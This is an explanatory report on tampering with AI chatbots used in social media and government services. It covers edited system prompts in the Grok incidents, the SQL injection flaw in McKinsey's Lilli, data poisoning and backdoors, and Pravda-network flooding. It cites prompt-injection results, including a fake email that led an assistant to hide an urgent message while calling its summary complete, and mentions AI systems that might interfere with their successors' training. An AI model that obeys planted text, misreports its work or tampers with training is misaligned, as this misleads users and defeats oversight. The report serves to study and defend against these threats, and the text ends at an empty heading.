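# Tampering with AI models as a threat to social media and federal information

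## What does it mean to tamper with an AI model?

The kind of AI model behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers used to turn text into a reply. Companies and governments use such models to answer the public's questions, rank and check social media posts, and summarise documents for officials. Tampering with a model means making an unauthorised change to the model, its instructions, its files or the machine that runs it, so that it says or does something different. Such a change matters most in a public information system, meaning a service that many people, or the officials who serve them, use to learn what is true, such as a social platform or a government agency's website.

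US benefits agencies are adopting chatbots to deal with the public. Some states are rolling out chatbots that answer questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Advocates quoted there warn that there is little evidence of safeguards. The Social Security Administration uses a chatbot as the first point of contact for its phone help, according to AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*.

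### One question, five layers

Suppose a woman who receives food stamps through the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) asks her state agency's chatbot whether she has to report $200 in cash that her brother gave her. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) gives a very similar question as an example of one that caseworkers in benefits programs might encounter. The gift counts as income, and off-the-shelf models usually, but not always, get this right.

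Her question first reaches ordinary software, which consists of a web page and a program behind it. The program assembles the text the model will receive, passes it on, and carries out any action the model requests, such as looking up a case record. To tamper at this stage, an attacker must be able to change that program or one of the many free components used in it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes such an attack on AI software. In late 2022, an attacker published a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models. The standard installation tool installed the malicious package instead of the real one, and the package then collected user names and system files from users' machines. That attacker was after data, but code installed this way could often change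 a chatbot's answers as well.

The program then puts the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, in front of her question. Here the instructions are to answer from the agency's handbook, use plain language, and send urgent cases to the phone line. The user normally does not see them. Changing them requires an administrator's login or write access to a settings file, but no knowledge of machine learning. In 2025, an unauthorised edit of this kind altered the replies of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

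An attacker can also tamper with the documents that the software gives the model. Benefit rules keep changing after a model's training ends, so the software searches the agency's policy manual and adds the relevant passages to the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone who can edit a page that the software will retrieve can interfere in two ways. They can falsify the rule about cash gifts, or they can use prompt injection, which means placing text in the page that the model takes in as data but follows as an instruction. Prompt injection works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The taxonomy supplies most of the field's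 vocabulary, including "resource control", the power to alter material that a model will take in when it answers.

All this text goes to the model itself, which consists of billions of numbers called weights, arranged in layers, that determine how it responds. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes two rounds of training that set the weights. In the first, developers start with more or less random numbers and adjust them, using an enormous collection of text, until the model predicts the next word well. The second round, called fine-tuning, is much smaller and makes the model able to hold a conversation.

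That history gives an attacker two ways to tamper with the model. An attacker with what the NIST taxonomy calls "training data control" can plant material in the data the model learns from, which is data poisoning. One with "model control" can change the weights directly. Either method can leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the benefits case, the model might answer every question correctly except those that mention a particular county.

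Who can access a model's weights depends on how the developer releases them. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, though a modified copy harms an agency only if it ends up on the agency's server. A closed model stays on infrastructure its provider controls. Code for America, a civic technology non-profit, is working with the AI company Anthropic on tools for benefits caseworkers that use Anthropic's closed model Claude, according to Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026). An office that uses such a tool cannot inspect the weights it depends on.

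The last place to tamper with a model is the machine that runs it. Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference, and it happens on specialised processors, usually in a data centre that the agency does not own. The operator loads the weights into memory, often after rounding them to fewer digits to save space. To interfere at this stage, an attacker needs administrative control of the server, or at least some access to the same hardware. Researchers have altered weights in memory. The rounding step is also a weak point. Smith and Ingram cite experiments in which a model misbehaved only after someone had compressed it.

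The NIST taxonomy does not cover all five layers. Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks that exploit the statistical way models learn, and leave attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity. The taxonomy therefore largely excludes an attacker who steals an administrator's password and rewrites the system prompt. Specialists can sensibly divide the work this way, but the division is a poor guide to where attacks will come from. Smith and Ingram argue that, for an attacker who already has access to the system, ordinary hacking is often more practical than the mathematical attacks that fill the academic literature.

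### Integrity, and what it is not

Security specialists sort harms to a system into three categories, which US law also uses for federal information. The U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* describes integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", confidentiality as preserving restrictions on access and disclosure, and availability as timely and reliable access. An AI model has integrity if it has not changed since an authorised party approved it.

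If thieves copy the agency's model, confidentiality has failed, but the woman asking about her $200 still gets the right answer. The theft may matter to her later, since attackers who know a model's weights can design stronger attacks on it. If the service goes down, availability has failed, and she sees an error message and calls instead. If integrity fails, she gets a fluent, courteous reply that wrongly tells her she doesn't need to report the gift, and nothing on her screen indicates a problem.

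In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that integrity has been neglected compared with availability and confidentiality. Companies work to prevent outages because outages cost them revenue, and the theft of weights has received some serious study, but no comparable framework exists for integrity. Their argument about incentives seems right as far as it goes, because customers can tell when a service is down but have no easy way to tell when someone has altered it.

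The NIST taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse, for attacks in which a user gets around a model's restrictions to obtain, for example, dangerous instructions. Misuse is a real problem, but mostly a different one, because the person who receives the altered output requested it.

### Provenance, hashes and signatures

Integrity is easy to confuse with provenance, the record of who made a model, from what data and by what steps. NIST's glossary entry for *provenance* also includes ownership, location and later changes. If a company trains a model with a backdoor and publishes the files, an agency can download them and confirm that they match the release exactly, but the model will still have the backdoor. If somebody alters an honest laboratory's files on a download site, the laboratory's record of how it made the model is still accurate, but it no longer describes the files that the agency has.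 A buyer needs assurance of both integrity and provenance, and even from a full record of origin, the buyer learns only whom to trust or distrust.

The standard tool for checking a file's integrity is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the file. Under SHA-256, a hash function standardised by NIST, the word "hello" produces a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" produces one beginning 185f8db3, although the computer's encodings of the two words differ by only one binary digit. The same calculation works on a file of model weights many gigabytes long, and changing any one weight produces a different fingerprint. A forger has no realistic way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint, since NIST approves only functions for which finding two inputs with the same output is computationally infeasible.

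Someone who can replace a file on a website can probably also replace the hash printed next to it. A digital signature addresses this weakness by using a private key that only the maker holds. The maker calculates the file's hash and transforms it with the private key, and anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that this maker signed this exact file. A signature verifies the file's origin and integrity but, as NIST's glossary entry *digital signature* notes, it does not keep the contents secret.

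The federal government already signs documents so that readers can detect tampering. The Government Publishing Office (GPO) signs the official PDF of the statute on information security to attest that nobody has altered the file since its release. If someone alters such a file, Adobe's reader displays a yellow warning. But people can easily skip this check. A version of GPO's guidance archived in 2020 explains that many web browsers open PDFs without Adobe's software, so validation may never happen, and that printing a signed file to a new PDF produces a copy that keeps the eagle seal and the words "Authenticated U.S. Government Information" but has no signature.

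A signature on model weights would show that the weights match what the signer released, but not that the signer was honest. It also would not cover the system prompt, the policy manual, the software or the machine.

Signatures also depend on cryptography that may turn out to have weaknesses. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public and said that NIST's newer post-quantum standards are unaffected. They did not name the algorithms, so the public cannot yet tell whether any common signature scheme is affected.

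### Who tampers, and what does not count

An outsider has no login but can publish web pages, software packages and whole models, and wait for someone to use them. An insider is an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access to the prompt, the documents or the weights. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls, and junior engineers who handle training data every day.

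A vendor has every right to change its own model, but it tampers when it secretly departs from what it promised the customer, for instance by serving a cheaper model under the name of a better one. Rescorla writes that using a hosted model means trusting the provider to give appropriate answers.

States have money, patience and intelligence services, and they can work through any of the other actors by recruiting an insider or pressuring a vendor. Banerjee and Aarne judge states the most likely to attack a model's integrity, and financially motivated criminals much less likely, because ransomware pays better. These are informed judgements about motive rather than counts of incidents. They also include terrorist groups and, more speculatively, AI systems that might interfere with the training of their successors.

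Most wrong answers are ordinary mistakes rather than the result of tampering. Gosciak and colleagues tested a working chatbot that the company Nava had built for SNAP caseworkers in Los Angeles. With no attacker involved, it got 15 per cent of their deliberately difficult questions wrong. A single wrong answer about a cash gift is therefore almost no evidence of tampering, and an attacker who corrupted only a handful of answers could hide them among the ordinary mistakes.

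Bias that a developer has chosen openly is not tampering either. A company may decide that its model should lean one way on contested questions, announce it, and let customers go elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne regard even a covertly planted political slant as the least worrying kind of subversion, because evaluators can expose it by repeatedly asking the model sensitive questions. They concede, though, that people disagree about what neutral would look like. Whether a slanted sentence results from tampering depends on how the slant got there, which cannot be determined from the sentence alone. The same sentence could come from an honest error, an announced policy or a secret edit.

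### Why public information systems attract attackers

A false statement on an agency's web page is visible to reporters, advocates and the agency's own staff, and earlier versions survive in archives. One change to a chatbot can reach just as many people, but each person sees only their own answer. Users who compare conflicting answers learn little about whether the model was tampered with because, as Rescorla points out, many models give different replies to the same prompt on different occasions.

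Trained staff might catch the errors before they reach the public. Gosciak and colleagues gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations, who averaged about four years' experience, a test of 45 questions on SNAP rules. The 31 who worked unaided scored 49 per cent. The others saw a chatbot suggestion beside each question, and the researchers had fixed in advance which suggestions would be wrong. On the easiest questions, a wrong suggestion cut the caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds. Yet even those with the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53 to 73 per cent of the time, scored 8 points higher overall than those with no chatbot.

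The researchers were studying ordinary error, but their method comes close to simulating a tampered tool because people, rather than a model, chose where it would mislead. The test asked caseworkers not to look things up, which they can do in a real office, so the damage may well be smaller in practice. Still, a chatbot with a few planted falsehoods could leave its users better informed on average, so they would have good reason to keep using it.

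## What happens when someone changes a chatbot's instructions?

The system prompt is the easiest place to tamper with a chatbot. It is plain text that takes a minute to edit, and the new wording applies to every user from the next question on. If someone added a line to the benefits agency's prompt saying that gifts from relatives are not income, the woman with the $200 would probably get a wrong answer, and so would everyone else who asked that afternoon.

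A short edit to a chatbot's instructions can greatly change its answers. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) quotes Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, a journalism non-profit: "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people." He was talking about Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers users on the social platform X when they tag it in a post. Between February and July 2025, changes to Grok's instructions publicly embarrassed xAI three times.

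### Grok, February to July 2025

Over the weekend of 22 and 23 February, users who asked Grok "Who is the biggest misinformation spreader?" saw, in the reasoning it displays before an answer, a reference to an instruction not to name Donald Trump or Elon Musk. Reporters got the same result once, according to TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (2025), but by Sunday morning Grok was naming Trump again. One user had posted screenshots of the instruction, which VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* quotes: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation."

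Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction in posts on X. Fortune's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (2025) quotes him as saying that an employee made the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation." He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk was not involved, and that the company reversed the edit as soon as users pointed it out. Outsiders could confirm that the instruction existed and roughly when it disappeared, but they had only Babuschkin's word for who wrote it and who knew about it. His posts, as the press reported them, do not show how long it had been in force.

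By xAI's account, the second incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok started inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. When someone asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then moved on to South Africa, according to AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025). Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that many were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then announced that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic."

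Grok's behaviour is not in dispute. Aric Toler, a *New York Times* reporter, documented it on the day, and two news outlets confirmed it independently, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The evidence for the cause and the start time is xAI's statement. A version of the inserted text circulated, but it came from Grok itself. According to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, xAI did not explain how an unauthorised person had gained access to the system prompt or why the company had not noticed at first.

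xAI did not name a culprit, but it promised to stop its employees from changing the prompt without review, which suggests an insider made the edit. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* speculates that Musk, who had been promoting similar claims that week, was behind the edit, but admits it has no proof.

A day after the edit, Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that this was a side effect, because the circulated text included an instruction to distrust mainstream narratives. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that xAI attributed the Holocaust reply to the same edit, but The Decoder wrote on 19 May that the company had not clarified the matter.

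In July, xAI made the changes itself. Over the 4 July weekend, it added lines to Grok's published prompt, including an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect." Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code that feeds the bot brought back what xAI called "a set of deprecated instructions." The next day, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and wrote that people with Jewish surnames keep turning up in extreme left-wing activism.

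xAI stated that the update was live for 16 hours. That would put its end at about 6 p.m. Eastern time on 8 July, which is when, according to Czopek, Grok's account began disowning its earlier posts, so the timing is plausible. The cause is less settled. xAI's apology blamed the code update and described the fault as independent of the underlying language model. Musk had already blamed a bot "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July, the day of the apology, he wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level," a post that Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces. All of these may have contributed. Since xAI had made a deliberate change and an accidental one within days of each other, outsiders had no good way to separate their effects.

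If xAI's account is right, the July posts did not result from tampering, because authorized people changed the system, partly by mistake.

### Were xAI's promises kept?

After the May incident, xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on "every prompt change that we make to Grok," as quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The company also said it would add checks so that no employee could change the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed.

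The July posts came less than two months later. A monitoring team that worked as promised should have caught praise of Hitler quickly, although it is unclear how early in the 16 hours the worst posts appeared.

Publishing prompts did work for a while. In mid-July, xAI found that when a user asked its new model, Grok 4, for its surname, it would search the web and return the "MechaHitler" joke. When asked for an opinion, it would look up what Musk thought. The company dealt with both problems by editing the prompt, and Willison (2025), a programmer who follows these changes closely, could link to the exact new lines, including one that begins "Responses must stem from your independent analysis." By November, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited only two of eight companies, xAI and Anthropic, with publishing their prompts.

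xAI then seems to have stopped publishing updates to the prompts. In September 2026 its GitHub page showed updates to other projects that month, but the last update to the prompts was dated 18 November 2025. xAI had rewritten the prompts several times in July 2025 alone, so a lapse in publication seems more likely than ten months without a change.

There is little outside evidence on the other two promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave xAI a failing grade and found no evidence of "a meaningful safety team." This is discouraging but weak evidence here, because xAI did not answer the institute's survey and the people who monitor a chatbot's replies for problems need not belong to a safety team.

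### An outsider at McKinsey

An outsider may also be able to reach a chatbot's prompt. The consulting firm McKinsey has an internal chatbot called Lilli, built for its more than 43,000 employees. On 28 February 2026, the security company CodeWall had an autonomous AI agent try to break into it without a login. Within two hours, according to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent could read and write to the whole production database. The software had more than 200 entry points, and 22 of them required no login. One had a very old type of flaw called SQL injection, in which a program pastes outside text into a database command and the database executes that text as part of the command.

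Lilli's system prompts were in the same database. CodeWall argues that an attacker could have rewritten them with a single command, and that consultants would have trusted the resulting advice because it came from their own firm's tool. CodeWall does not report changing any prompts, and says it tested only as much as it needed to confirm each flaw.

The flaw is credible, because McKinsey acknowledged the problems and fixed them within hours of learning about them. The scale of the access is harder to judge. CodeWall lists 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a commentary by a writer with no access to McKinsey's systems, objects that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof and did not clearly separate what its agent could have reached from what it did reach. CodeWall also sells this kind of testing. Some retellings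 go further than CodeWall's account. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* refers to "95 writable system prompts," but CodeWall's figure of 95 includes model settings as well as prompts, and CodeWall describes no attempt to overwrite any of them.

*McKinsey AI chatbot hacked to potentially access thousands of files* reports that McKinsey's investigation "identified no evidence that client data or client confidential information were accessed" by CodeWall or anyone else. This statement addresses confidentiality but not integrity, so it leaves open the most important question, which is whether anyone altered a prompt while the flaw was open. CodeWall maintains that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail." The commentary calls this too absolute, since a company that logs database changes and keeps earlier versions of its prompts might well detect the change.

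### Review, logs and publication

Two-person approval, where an edit goes live only after a second person agrees to it, is the obvious defence against a lone employee, and it would probably have been enough in February 2025. In May, however, someone got around xAI's existing review process for prompt changes, as the company admitted in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). Approval is a barrier only if the software blocks unapproved prompts from loading.

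The check also has to cover every route instructions can take to the model. In July the old instructions came in with a code update, so a reviewer who looked only at edits to the prompt might never have seen them. An intruder in McKinsey's database would have bypassed the reviewers. Approval by a second person offers little protection against the executives Banerjee and Aarne worry about, because that person probably works for them.

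A change log records who edited what and when. It helps investigators only if the intruder cannot edit it too and someone suspects that something is wrong. In both February and May, users noticed a problem before xAI did. The May edit was easy to notice because the chatbot answered questions about baseball with comments about South African farmers. Gizmodo remarks that language models are very hard to manipulate with precision, and such clumsy results reveal an edit. But a false line about one benefit rule would not produce such strange answers, and it could stay in a prompt for months.

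MLOps Community's *Prompt Deployment Goes Wrong* recommends releasing prompt changes gradually, as engineers do with new models, and using measurements to decide when to reverse them. This would limit the reach of a mistake like the one in May. I would not expect it to catch a falsehood on a narrow topic, because that would barely change the average of any measurement.

Publishing the prompt lets people outside the company review it. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024, with a log of changes. These prompts do not apply when another organisation connects Claude to its own software, as a benefits agency or its contractor might. The agency or contractor then writes its own instructions, which Anthropic's page does not show.

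A published prompt is also only a copy of the text on the company's server that shapes the chatbot's answers, and nothing forces the two to match. In July 2025, xAI blamed the antisemitic posts on a set of instructions, one of which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that this line appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts, which the company was updating by hand. For 16 hours, then, anyone who consulted the public page saw only some of Grok's instructions. A cryptographic hash would not have helped, because readers can calculate the hash of the published file but have no running prompt to compare it with.

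Asking a chatbot for its instructions is not a reliable way to learn them. In February, Grok's output did contain the real instruction, but people could be sure of that only because xAI confirmed it. In July 2025, Willison passed on a report that Grok 4 Heavy, a $300-a-month version, was refusing to reveal its prompt. He then corrected himself twice, noting that the refusal might have been a display fault, or that the fragments users had extracted might have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which the model had found by searching. He concluded that there was no way to tell.

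A chatbot's behaviour can also change while its prompt stays the same. The Decoder cites tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects that the company had adjusted the model in some other way. The evidence for this is thin, since Grok's answers vary, and AFP reported in May that Grok had recently named Musk as the likely "biggest disinformation spreader on X." Still, nobody could have ruled out such an adjustment by reading the published prompt.

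Publishing the prompt is still useful because outsiders can hold the company to it, as Willison did. Proving which prompt is running would require the server itself to produce cryptographic evidence that outsiders can check.

Even that proof would not have prevented Grok's inflammatory statements in August 2026. Users of X put the text in their own profiles, and Grok repeated it, falsely accusing Musk of viewing child sexual abuse material and calling for his assassination, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). The users could do this without access to the system prompt because Grok read their profiles.

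## Can outsiders steer a model through the text it reads?

Other public chatbots, like Grok, read text written by strangers. The six chatbots that Americans use most can all search the web, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), and whoever writes a page they find has some influence over the answer.

### How a searching chatbot builds an answer

In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. Zelensky had not banned it, and it had never been available in Ukraine.

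A chatbot with web search turns such a question into search terms and sends them to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of pages. The chatbot's software downloads some of the pages, extracts their text and gives the model passages from them along with the question. The model then writes a reply from this text, often with links. None of these steps establishes whether a page is true. If the only pages that closely match the question assert that the ban happened, the model has little else to go on. NewsGuard reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact.

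The software can label each passage as coming from the operator, the user or a web page, and developers train models to prioritize instructions from the operator and the user. But the labels are themselves part of the text, and although training makes the model likely to follow that priority, the software doesn't enforce it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, the flaw CodeWall found at McKinsey, by sending the database its command and the outside text separately. Current language models have no equivalent. For this reason, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that prompt injection may never be fully solved within the model, SuperAlign reports. OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025, according to The Decoder.

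An outsider can therefore attempt prompt injection through any page, post or email that a model might read. An outsider can also publish the same falsehood on so many pages that a search is likely to return some of them. This flooding involves no hidden command, so even a model that never treated data as an instruction would be exposed to it when it summarises search results.

### How often does prompt injection work?

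Gray Swan, a security company, ran a three-week competition with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes to measure how easily outsiders can steer a model through the text it reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Each participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or an advert on a web page, that the model would read while doing a job for somebody else. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. In one successful attack, a fake marketing email led the assistant to mark a message about an urgent deadline as read, leave it out of its summary, and present the summary as complete.

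About 3 per cent of the 272,000 attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers treat their figures as an upper bound for attacks of this type, because participants could read the conversation so far and knew which action to aim for, advantages a real attacker would usually lack. But even a low rate per attempt is a risk when anyone can post a thousand comments, and the success rate stayed roughly constant throughout the competition.

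In August 2026, OpenAI reported that attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05 per cent of the time, while attacks hidden in outside content succeeded against the three GPT-5.6 models 2.94 to 3.77 per cent of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). In October, typed attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Sol 0.01 per cent of the time and hidden attacks 2.87 per cent, going by the scores in Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. If the tests are comparable, OpenAI has nearly eliminated typed attacks but made much less progress against hidden ones.

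Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 are better. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which the model operated a web browser. On a Gray Swan test that allows 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the German consultancy ctsd, gives a higher secondhand figure for Opus 5 of 4.8 per cent for attacks through documents and similar content, compared with 8.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

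The success rate of these attacks depends so heavily on the test that a single number for a model means little. VentureBeat reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with Anthropic's safeguards switched on. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance, 200 attempts would almost always produce a success, so some tasks must be far harder to attack than others.

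The developers also choose what to publish. VentureBeat's comparison of documents from spring 2026 lists no injection results from Google and one score, against known attacks, from OpenAI. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for reporting a decline in Mythos 5's resistance to injection under a reassuring headline. *FrontierBreach*, by the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, though PromptArmor has an interest in finding them.

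Nearly all these tests measure harmful actions, such as sending a file to the wrong person. Some are directly relevant to social media, since the Gray Swan scenarios included a content moderation dashboard. But the tests are only a rough guide to how often a hidden line on a web page would make a chatbot tell the woman with the $200 something false.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites launched in April 2022, is the best-known suspected case of flooding. The sites copy material from Russian state media and sympathetic influencers and publish it in dozens of languages under names that suggest unrelated local outlets. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the network to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles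 in 2024. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), a later NewsGuard audit, reports a count of 6.3 million in 2025 on nearly 300 active sites.

Hardly anybody reads the network's sites. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers, according to NewsGuard. This small audience is the main reason to suspect that the content is meant for machines. NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling a conference there in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI." His claim is weaker evidence because propagandists have reason to boast.

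Links to the sites also appear in sources that both people and models rely on. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found them in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to each other's posts. Some notes used the links to debunk a pro-Kremlin story and others to justify one. ChatGPT and Gemini also drew on the sites without disclosing their Russian connection. Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026) explains that this differs from ordinary propaganda because the user may never see the original page, only an answer based on it. The same pages can also enter a model's training data, but a chatbot that links to a Pravda article has most likely found it by searching.

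### A third, or one in twenty?

In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three prompts for each claim. The prompts were "innocent" (a neutral question about the claim), "leading" (worded as if the claim were true) and "malign" (a request for help spreading it). Of the 450 answers, 33.55 per cent repeated the falsehood, 48.22 per cent debunked it and the rest did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to false stories on Pravda sites.

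Seven weeks later, other researchers got a very different result. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok on 22 April. The researchers worked in Manchester and Bern, and in each city they typed the same 13 prompts into four sessions of each chatbot, which produced 416 answers in total. Only 21 answers, or 5 per cent, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, but only four of them did so to support the false claim.

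The choice of prompts explains part of the gap. The *Misinformation Review* team took five of its prompts from NewsGuard and wrote five more on details so obscure that only Pravda sites covered them, but the other three concerned claims that major news outlets had already debunked. A third of NewsGuard's prompts came from a pretend propagandist, and some included instructions meant to get around the chatbots' safeguards. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends this by pointing out that real propagandists use chatbots too, but a propagandist who asks for a false article and gets one has not been misled. The headline figure doesn't show how often ordinary users would be misled, because it amounts to 151 answers and the malign prompts alone produced 150. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard told DW, the German broadcaster, that innocent and leading prompts also drew falsehoods,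 as the Truth Social question shows.

The two teams also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim "only with a caveat urging caution," while the other team counted only answers that confirmed the claim. An answer that described the ban as reported but unverified could therefore count as misinformation for NewsGuard but not for the other team. The *Misinformation Review* article goes a little too far in saying NewsGuard lumped repeated claims together with claims that chatbots flagged as disinformation, because NewsGuard's published rules class a flagged claim as a debunk.

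Timing probably mattered less. NewsGuard argues that its audits test claims in the month they spread, and that replications come out lower because reliable reporting has caught up by the time they are run. But the claims in this audit dated from as far back as April 2022. The selection of chatbots may have mattered more, but outsiders can't check because NewsGuard did not publish a score for each one.

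The two studies nearly agree on a simpler measure, how often the chatbots linked to Pravda stories. About 12 per cent of the answers in NewsGuard's study did so, compared with 8 per cent in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. The studies differ mostly on how the chatbots handled this material and why it was there.

The *Misinformation Review* team attributes the Pravda citations it found to "data voids", topics on which reliable pages are scarce. All 34 citations came from NewsGuard's prompts or from the obscure ones the team had written. The team reasons that if the network had succeeded in "grooming" the models, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of prompts. This is decent evidence that the network had not changed the models' general outlook. It is much weaker evidence against flooding, since someone who floods the web should expect to succeed exactly where there is little competition.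 The team also acknowledges that people may create data voids on purpose. *Talking points*, an investigation by Maristany de las Casas (2025) for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, likewise raises the possibility that states target such gaps. The shortage of reliable pages explains why an attack would work, but it doesn't show whether anyone is attacking.

### What later audits found

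NewsGuard's later figures for typical users are lower than its first headline figure. In April 2026 Marchl and colleagues tested Claude, which had done best in NewsGuard's earlier audits, on ten pro-Kremlin claims. Claude repeated a falsehood in three of 20 answers to innocent and leading prompts, and cited Russian state-affiliated media in all three. In seven earlier audits it had cited such media 4 per cent of the time on similar prompts. NewsGuard calls this a sharp increase, but three answers are weak evidence of a trend.

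The July 2026 experiment by NPR and NewsGuard is more informative, partly because it left out the malign prompts and included a comparison with ordinary search. The researchers put 30 questions, based on 15 recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, to six chatbots. The chatbots debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time, and they left it unchallenged less often than a search engine's first page of links did. The AI summaries that now appear above search results did worse than the links, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the claim most of the time. Google objected that many of the answers counted as failures contained useful context and that people rarely ask such questions. Both points are fair, and the second applies to every audit here, because none of them measures how often the public encounters these falsehoods.

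How easily outsiders can steer a model seems to depend heavily on the supply of reliable pages. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are wrong more often where there are many questionable sources and few good ones. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, found that 11 chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 33 per cent of the time when asked in Mandarin and 24 per cent in English. They attribute the difference to the sources and systems the chatbots rely on in each language.

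### Planting a preference in an assistant's memory

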